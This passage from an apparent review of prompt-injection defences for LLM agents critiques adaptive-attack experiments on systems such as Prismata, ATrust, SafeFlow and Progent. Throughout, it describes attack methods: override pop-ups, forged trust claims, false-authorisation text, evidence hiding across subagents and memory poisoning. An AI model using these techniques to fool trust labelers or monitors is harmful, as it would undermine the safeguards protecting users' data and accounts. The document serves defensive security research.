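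*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents that limits the effects of a mistaken endorsement. Endorsement is an explicit operation in the language, so a reviewer can find every place where a program raises trust. Machine-checked proofs show that endorsing a value leaves the language's confidentiality guarantee intact. A mistaken endorsement could still make Alice's agent buy the wrong thing, but it wouldn't remove the protection on her private data.

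### Experiments that impose the failure

If the models resist every attack in an ordinary test, the results reveal little about how well these limits work, because the limits are never needed. Some researchers have instead deliberately made the models fail and measured what happened next.

#### Wrong labels and grants

Tran-Truong and colleagues kept DelegateGuard's enforcement code fixed and changed the labels and grants it received. They used 45 attacks in five office workflows, such as summarising a contract or reviewing code. The attacks were of three kinds, 15 of each: sending data to an outside address, giving a helper more authority than its parent had, and acting after the user had cancelled the task. They paired every attack with a harmless action that the workflow needed. The table gives six of their eleven configurations.

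| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels and grant | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Missing labels | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Outside address allowed | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Missing labels and outside address allowed | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Wrong label, outside the grant | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Permission to send missing | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

Missing labels alone did no harm because the grant still didn't include the outside address. Once the grant included it, every attack succeeded except those that followed a cancelled task.

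Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that label errors do the most damage when a grant is also too broad. The table doesn't support this, because the outside address let 30 attacks through whether or not labels were missing. The better conclusion is that the limit on destinations contained the label error in these attacks.

It wouldn't contain every label error. In a separate test, an agent tried five times to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt because of the data's labels. DelegateGuard requires those labels to be a subset of the labels in the grant. Data with no labels always passes this check, so removing the labels would presumably have let all five attempts through.

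Even correct labels don't prevent every leak. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores content can't stop secrets from leaving through an action that the task permits and whose results an attacker can see. In conversations run with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard cut leaking workflows from 38 of 45 to 9 of 45. The nine that still leaked were all code reviews, where the agent was allowed to post a public comment. Alice's agent would have the same problem if her task required public replies to reviews.

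DelegateGuard's labels describe the type of data and come from the software that supplies it, not from a language model's judgement of who wrote a web page. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how two limits interact, but only indirect evidence about Prismata or SA-CUA.

#### Subagents that obey the attacker

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tests what happens when a model obeys the attacker completely. In the paper's system, ELBA, an agent acts by writing programs in Haskell. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it could have effects the policy forbids. To read outside data, the agent calls a subagent, which can use tools but can't relax its parent's policy. Once the subagent has read untrusted data, a library lowers its privileges to those of the data's source. This is the low-water mark policy described earlier, applied to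 each subagent separately.

On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, all four models resisted all 105 standard attacks even without a policy, so the attacks couldn't be used to test whether the policy worked. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed ELBA to make the attacks succeed. They added code that deleted a subagent's real task whenever its input contained the marker used in the benchmark's injections, leaving the attacker's text as the subagent's only instruction. Each model faced 735 attacks with the policy and 735 without it.

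| Model | Attacks resisted: no policy | Attacks resisted: policy | Tasks completed: no policy | Tasks completed: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policy stopped every attack. The benchmark's scoring program marked 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues checked all 29 by hand and found no violations. However, the policy also blocked legitimate actions, which reduced the share of user tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

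This is strong evidence that enforcement can work even when the model reading untrusted text has failed completely. But the labels were correct throughout because they came from the sources of the data, whereas Eve would attack the labels themselves.

A matching test for a trust-derivation pipeline would replace the labeler with code that assigns the most permissive allowed label whenever the input contains the attacker's text. The other rules would stay in place, and the attacks that still succeeded would measure the damage those rules fail to prevent. Nikolić and colleagues did something close to this when they marked a single GitLab field as trusted, but they relied on fixed injections to fool the agent. Forcing the agent to follow the injected instructions as well would give a cleaner result.

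### When a wrong label is stored

Storing labels saves money, but it also makes errors last longer. Suppose a labeler makes a random over-permissive error 1% of the time. If it labels an element afresh on each of 100 visits, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and on average one visit is affected. If the first label is stored and reused, there is a 99% chance that no visit is affected and a 1% chance that all 100 are. The average is the same, but an attacker who finds a stored error can rely on it until someone removes it.

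Villa, Tan and colleagues found that Prismata can reuse many labels because pages on the same site share much of their structure. This reuse can also spread the labeler's ordinary errors. If it misjudges a form that appears on every product page, Eve can use the error on any of those pages. An error caused by Eve's own wording should spread less, because part of Prismata's cache stores answers to complete requests. An answer that depends on her wish list's title should be reused only where the same title appears.

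SA-CUA's rules can spread an error to other pages, because all pages whose addresses fit one template share the same rules. If the model writes the rules from Eve's post, the post's structure could lead to a bad rule that then applies to pages she has never touched. However, the model that proposes the rules doesn't see her words, so she would have to cause the error without them, and the audit would have to miss it.

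Desktop applications have no web addresses to distinguish one screen from another, so SA-CUA combines the rules from all the captured screens of an application, including any errors in them. If each of 20 screens independently had a 1% chance of producing a bad rule, the combined set would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one. Seip and colleagues don't combine rules across web templates because doing so can expose untrusted content. They consider it safe in desktop applications because container names stay the same from screen to screen.

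Agents that remember data between tasks need to store its labels too. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker wrote the bank account number on the invoice, the danger appears only with Tuesday's request. The system stores and restores each result with its label, so the account number is still untrusted on Tuesday. In tests that spread tasks over several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Turning on the label checks also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 62.5% to 35.3%. But if a labeler had marked the invoice as trusted on Monday, the system would preserve that mistake.

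*PerMIT* stores users' approvals for as long as it keeps the relevant local copy, so a careless approval can last just as long.

None of these studies demonstrates an attack on stored labels. Villa, Tan and colleagues measured how much their cache saves but did not report testing it with a wrong label. Seip and colleagues measured how well rules transfer between ordinary pages, and Girrens and Wang tested delayed attacks on data with correct labels. The risk from a stored error is therefore an inference from how the systems work, and these results don't show how easily Eve could exploit it.

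Developers can reduce the risk with little effort by keeping each user's cache separate, so that labels from Eve's agent never reach Alice's, and by deleting stored labels when a site changes its layout. They can also relabel stored elements from time to time and keep the stricter answer. A random error that occurs 1% of the time would appear in two independent labelings only once in 10,000 cases. An error caused by the page itself would probably appear in both, so a person should still review the rules that apply to the most pages.

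## What adaptive tests of these pipelines show

The attacks on agents and detectors described earlier are indirect evidence about labelers. Researchers have also attacked complete pipelines, which gives better evidence. Villa and Tan attacked Prismata. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, attacked a defence that trusts more content as a task proceeds. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, attacked a defence that labels risky data as it passes between cooperating agents. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attacked Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates.

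| Test | What the attacker changed | Component under attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismata, adaptive | Three kinds of pop-up | Not stated | Not described |
| ATrust, claim of trust | One sentence added to each injection | Model that admits content | None, fixed text |
| ATrust, automated | Wording of each injection | Not stated | Automated, number of attempts not given |
| SafeFlow, injections | Text in retrieved documents | Model that reconstructs context | None, three fixed texts |
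| SafeFlow, evasion | How a harmful task appears in the workflow | Evidence the defence relies on | Not described |
| Progent | Wording of the injection | Model that updates the rules | None, one handwritten template |

None of these researchers reports how the success rate grew with the number of attempts, so the results can't be compared with the budget curves that Kurakin and colleagues measured for bare models.

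### Prismata

Most of the attacks on Prismata were fixed in advance. Villa and Tan put pop-ups resembling advertisements on WebArena sites to lure the agent to a malicious website. Different kinds of pop-up contained an apparent shortcut for the user's task, a claim that the task was already complete, or a command to ignore earlier instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the malicious content, for instance by clicking the link.

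| Pop-up | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Prismata | Attack steps neutralised | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 88.4% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average | 85.5% | 0.7% | 93.1% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

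This is a very good result against fixed attacks, and Prismata achieved it while leaving the agent able to complete tasks. With Prismata, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks when there was no attack, and almost as many under two of the three attacks.

The attack success rate still slightly overstates how well Prismata works. Prismata neutralises an attack step by removing the pop-up or making it read-only, and it failed to do so in 6.9% of steps on average. With shortcut pop-ups, it failed in 11.6% of steps, but only 2.1% of attacks succeeded. These two rates may not be directly comparable, because neutralisation is defined per step and an undefended agent may have several chances to click the same pop-up. But some attacks clearly failed only because the agent ignored them.

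#### What the pop-ups leave untested

The attacker supplies the link in a pop-up, so her text is always on the link's critical path. Prismata's strongest guarantee covers a different case, where Eve's review tries to make the agent press a button elsewhere on the page. The pop-ups test whether Biba parsing identifies an advertisement and whether the action gate rejects a link presented as helpful for the task. All three kinds of pop-up imitate the same type of content, so the labeler probably had to make much the same classification each time.

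Villa and Tan also used WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to make an agent misuse a site's own features. In one task, the attacker wants the agent to change the email address on the user's account, which is close to what Eve wants from Alice's agent. Prismata blocked every attack, but only one of 21 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent in one setting, and none of 21 in the other. If Prismata had made no difference, the single success would still have had a 50% chance of occurring in the undefended runs. The test therefore adds hardly any support for the off-path guarantee beyond what the design provides.

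#### The adaptive results

On 20 WebArena tasks, adaptive versions of the shortcut, completion and ignore attacks succeeded in 100%, 65% and 85% of tasks without Prismata, and in none with it.

The threat model includes an attacker who works on trust derivation over many rounds, but Villa and Tan don't report how many attempts were behind these figures or what feedback the attacker got after each one. They also don't say whether the attacker was trying to change the labels or to make the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent. If it was the latter, we would learn little about the labelers, because Prismata could remove a very persuasive pop-up as easily as a clumsy one.

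The undefended results don't settle this. The shortcut attack's success rate against the undefended agent rose from 63.9% to 100%, but the completion attack's fell from 92.5% to 65% and the ignore attack's from 100% to 85%. Falls that large would be very unlikely by chance if the 20 tasks were a random sample of the full set. These tasks may have been harder to attack, or rewording the pop-ups to mislead the labelers may have made them less convincing to the agent, in which case the labelers were a target.

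#### How much zero in 20 rules out

If an attack succeeds on each task with probability $p$, the formula used earlier for repeated attempts puts the chance of no successes in 20 tasks at $(1-p)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%.$$

Zero successes in 20 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 13.9%. Pooling the three attacks gives zero in 60 and an upper bound of 4.9%, but that bound is too low because all three attacks used the same 20 tasks. A researcher would need 299 independent tasks without a success to bring the bound below 1%.

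Even 13.9% would be a large improvement on 65% to 100%. The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the attacks that were run. If the search made five attempts per task, we can't infer from the result what would happen after 500, however many tasks it covered.

### ATrust

Prismata's labels can only fall as the parser moves down a page, whereas ATrust lets trust grow, because its designers think most defences throw away too much useful information. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send a friend everything in a bank account except the money for an electricity bill. The balance is 1,810.00. The electricity company's page shows the bill, 156.90, but also contains an injection meant to obtain the user's bank details. The detector PIGuard hid the whole page, so the agent guessed a bill of 100 and sent too much. With ATrust, the agent read the bill, ignored the injection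 and sent the correct 1,653.10.

ATrust starts by trusting only the user's request $q$. After each tool call, a small language model splits the result $o_t$ into segments and tags each one as related or unrelated to the task. Its input includes everything trusted so far. ATrust then shortens the related segments and adds them to the trusted set:

$$E_0 = \{q\}, \qquad E_t = E_{t-1} \cup \{g(s) : s \text{ is a segment of } o_t \text{ tagged as related}\}.$$

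Here $g$ is the shortening step. The agent uses the trusted set when it chooses the next action.

ATrust reads content to decide whether to endorse it. This fails the robustness condition described earlier, since Eve's words can affect the decision to trust them. The model also judges whether a segment is useful, not who wrote it, so it may trust a sentence by Eve that appears to help with the task. Once admitted, that sentence becomes part of the context the model uses to judge later segments.

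ATrust works well against fixed attacks. Zhang and Lu tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 long tasks and 560 injection cases in which agents often need to follow instructions from outside sources. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ATrust cut the attack success rate from 50.19% to 3.61% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 37.02% to 46.20%. When Zhang and Lu stopped the trusted set from growing, 14.04% of attacks succeeded, so the extra context seems to help the model reject ordinary injections.

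The choice of model mattered even more. Zhang and Lu fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,030 examples of useful, irrelevant and malicious content. When they replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose to 23.74%, and with Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, it rose to 35.06%. A large general-purpose model can evidently be a poor labeller when it has to read the attacker's text.

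#### Claiming to be trustworthy

The simplest adaptive attack on ATrust added one sentence to every original injection, claiming that the sources after it were trusted and useful. The success rate rose from 3.61% to 12.11%, or from about 20 of the 560 cases to about 68. Zhang and Lu wrote this sentence by hand and used it unchanged throughout, with no feedback to the attacker.

Zhang and Lu also tried PAIR, an automated method in which a language model rewrites an attack using the target's responses. It raised the success rate only to 8.26%, less than the fixed sentence did, perhaps because that sentence was aimed directly at the admission decision. They don't state whether PAIR was optimising against the admission model, the agent or both, or how many attempts it made. A search that started from the fixed sentence and received the admission model's tags as feedback might do much better than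 either.

Zhang and Lu's statement that ATrust is not yet fully robust to adaptive manipulation fits the results better than their claim that it is robust to these attacks, since a single sentence more than tripled the success rate. They base the stronger claim on both rates being far below the undefended 50.19%, but that figure comes from the original injections, so it isn't the right baseline for the strengthened ones.

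In Kanwat's tests, bare claims of approval were a weak attack on guards. They had a larger effect here, which supports the earlier suggestion that such claims work better when the model is used to decide what to trust.

### SafeFlow

SafeFlow protects systems in which several agents share a task. Suppose one agent reads a configuration file, another extracts a login token from it and a third drafts an email. Each step may look harmless, but together they send a secret to an outsider. SafeFlow uses seven labels, such as "sensitive read", "credential access" and "external send". A language model labels the original request and reconstructs the context of each step. Code copies the labels along the workflow, holds back irreversible actions and blocks any that would complete a forbidden path.

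This is only partly comparable to Alice's situation, because the labels describe what data or an action could do rather than who wrote the content, and because in many of the tests the harmful request comes from the user. But SafeFlow also relies on a language model that reads untrusted text, and Dai and colleagues tested what happens when that text is addressed directly to the model.

They put three kinds of injection in retrieved documents while keeping the rest of the workflow the same.

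| Injection | Attacks that succeeded | Risky actions that kept their source label | Risky paths reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| Override of instructions | 14.8% | 94.9% | 85.7% |
| False authorisation | 15.4% | 93.8% | 84.9% |
| Imitation of the expected output format | 14.1% | 96.2% | 86.1% |

The attack success rates changed little. In the main test without injections, 56 of 440 harmful workflows succeeded (95% confidence interval 9.9% to 16.2%). The other three rates fall inside this interval. If each test covered the same 440 workflows, only about 12 more succeeded with false authorisation than without injections.

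The other columns suggest that the injections did affect the model, mostly in ways that the attack success rate doesn't capture. The share of risky actions that lost their source label rose from 1.7% to as much as 6.2%, and the share of paths that the model failed to reconstruct rose from 8.3% to as much as 15.1%.

SafeFlow's rules probably explain why the damage stayed small. The model can supply evidence, but it can't clear a label or approve an action. Code keeps every label until an explicit release rule applies, and an irreversible action needs evidence that the task requires it and that its target is authorised. This is the same idea as letting a model remove trust but not grant it. However, all three injections were fixed texts, so the result doesn't show how well SafeFlow would withstand an attacker who revised them using the labels as feedback.

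#### Hiding the evidence

Dai and colleagues had more success when they changed the evidence than when they gave the model instructions. They hid the sensitive source, split the harmful task across agents, or disguised the tool or target. Between 20.9% and 24.5% of these attacks succeeded.

Some of that increase came from the attacks being stronger in general, since the success rate without a defence also rose, from 69.3% to between 84.1% and 88.0%. Dividing the success rate with the defence by the rate without it gives a fairer comparison. This ratio rose from 18% for the original attacks to between 24% and 29% for the adaptive ones, so SafeFlow became less effective, but the change is smaller than it appears from the raw rates.

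Even these may not have been the strongest attacks available. Dai and colleagues also wrapped the original requests in four published jailbreaks that were not designed for SafeFlow. Of these, JailBroken succeeded in 32.3% of cases and ReNeLLM in 25.5%. A general attack may be stronger than one designed around a defence, so researchers should test both and report the higher success rate.

### Progent and the missing standard

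Narisetty and colleagues argue that security research is about to repeat the mistake it made with the detectors and trained models described earlier. Newer defences enforce restrictions in program code outside the model, but researchers still judge them mostly by fixed benchmarks. The paper doesn't claim that these defences would fail in the same way. A program that blocks an action is harder to manipulate than a detector, and the attacker may have to reach her goal using only permitted actions.

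They propose that the attacker should know the policy and optimise her text against the deployed system. Where she can influence the labels, she should try to forge the origin of content. She should also try to persuade users to approve harmful actions and look for information leaked through side effects such as error messages. Researchers should measure attack success, the work the agent still completes, the number of approvals it requests and the extra computation required.

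Progent is a useful target because its deterministic code checks each action against rules that a language model writes. By default, this model can loosen the rules after reading tool results, which may contain the attacker's text, so its position is similar to a labeler's.

Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this with an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine, necessary step that had already been approved. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as the agent and to write the rules, and ran the same selection of AgentDojo tasks three times.

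| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey, and that this hurt the attack more than misleading the rule-writing model helped it. Eve would have a similar problem, because her review has to look harmless to the labeler and urgent to the agent. A search could try many wordings to find one that does both, but a handwritten template is a single attempt.

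Narisetty and colleagues also did not report the adaptive attack's success rate without Progent, so the experiment lacks a control. If the attack would have succeeded on only 5% of undefended tasks, the 2.6% success rate with Progent is little evidence that the defence works. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

The average for the adaptive attack varied by only 0.04 percentage points between runs, but each run repeated the same tasks with the same template and with the agent's randomness turned off. The small standard deviations therefore show that the measurement is repeatable, but not that other tasks or attacks would give the same result. The office tasks can't show any benefit from the defence, because the undefended agent resisted every attack on them.

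Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on this kind of enforcement, and their results have not been peer reviewed. However, they report that Progent's designers found similar rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o. They also report that Progent had drawbacks, cutting the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needing about 15 times as many model calls per task.

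### False facts and correct labels

A test can also fail by measuring too little. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) studied an agent's long-term memory, where each item's label comes from its delivery channel and not from a language model. The attacker couldn't change labels and used no hidden instructions, but added false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account.

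A language model generated these false memories in a single pass, without any search. They made up 1.2% of the memory but reduced accuracy on a standard set of questions from 85% to 30%. A four-stage screening system rejected none of the 360, because nothing in their wording marked them as false. Karunanidhi describes the result as a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve.

The labels were correct, but the system gave them too little weight. It ranked memories by their similarity to the question and added a bonus for trusted sources. With the original settings, the bonus could offset a similarity disadvantage of at most 0.175. The false memories imitated the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, so the bonus made no detectable difference.

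Karunanidhi then increased the penalty on untrusted memories to 0.245 points, when similarity could contribute at most 0.45. An untrusted memory now needed a similarity advantage of about

$$0.245 / 0.45 \approx 0.54$$

to outrank a trusted one. This stopped much of the damage when the useful memories were trusted. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, none of them survived the ranking for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%.

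Attack success rate alone would not reveal this failure, because a memory that returns nothing useful also never returns the attacker's answer. The same problem arises with a labeler that hides most of a page. Prismata's results are more convincing because Villa and Tan report completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

### What a convincing test needs

After each attempt, the attacker should receive the label of every element she influenced, so that her search can optimise against the labels. She should also be free to use the methods described earlier, including forged questions and instructions that address the labeler and the agent differently.

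Researchers should then report the labeler's failures separately from the agent's. Let $L$ be the event that the attacker gets the over-permissive label she needs, and $H$ the event that the agent carries out her instruction. If she can succeed only through a wrong label,

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \Pr[L] \times \Pr[H \mid L].$$

An attack success rate of 2% could mean that the labeler fails 2% of the time and the agent then always obeys the injection, or that the labeler always fails and the agent obeys 2% of the time. In the second case the labels don't work, and a more persuasive injection might break the system completely. Forcing the labeler to fail, as in the experiments described earlier, measures $\Pr[H \mid L]$ directly and shows how well the other limits contain an attack.

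The results should include the success rate after one attempt, ten, a hundred and several hundred. Cost is not a good reason to stop early. At the price given earlier for a 20-task run with Prismata, 500 rounds would cost about \$810, or about \$2,270 if caching saved nothing, plus the cost of the attacker's own model. But most of the search wouldn't need to run the agent, because the labelers can process saved pages. Villa and Tan already have a program that replays the steps of completed tasks through Prismata to find out which steps it would have blocked. They could adapt it to search for wrong labels.

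Two controls would make a low attack success rate easier to interpret. Running the final attacks on an undefended agent would show whether they still persuade it. The Progent test lacked this comparison. Running the same search against a deliberately weakened defence, such as a labeler that reads the whole page at once, would show whether the search can produce wrong labels when that should be easy. If it fails there too, its failure against the full defence is little evidence that the defence is robust.

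The attacker should also choose where to write, whether in pop-ups, reviews, usernames, wish lists or seller profiles, and the result for a site should be the highest attack success rate among its locations.

The 94 unprotected paths that Villa and Tan found on real pages would be a good starting point for an adaptive test of Prismata, which could measure whether the models still answer correctly there. Off the critical path, no search is necessary. A program can change Eve's review thousands of times and check that the action gate's input for the account settings button stays byte-for-byte identical.

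Finally, researchers should publish the code that runs the attack, along with the labelers' prompts and model versions. Villa and Tan describe a framework with a standard interface for adding new attacks, but their paper doesn't link to the code. Without it, nobody else can continue their search for attacks from where they stopped, or repeat it when a stronger attacking model appears. Researchers can publish the code without publishing the texts that worked, which they could share privately with developers first.
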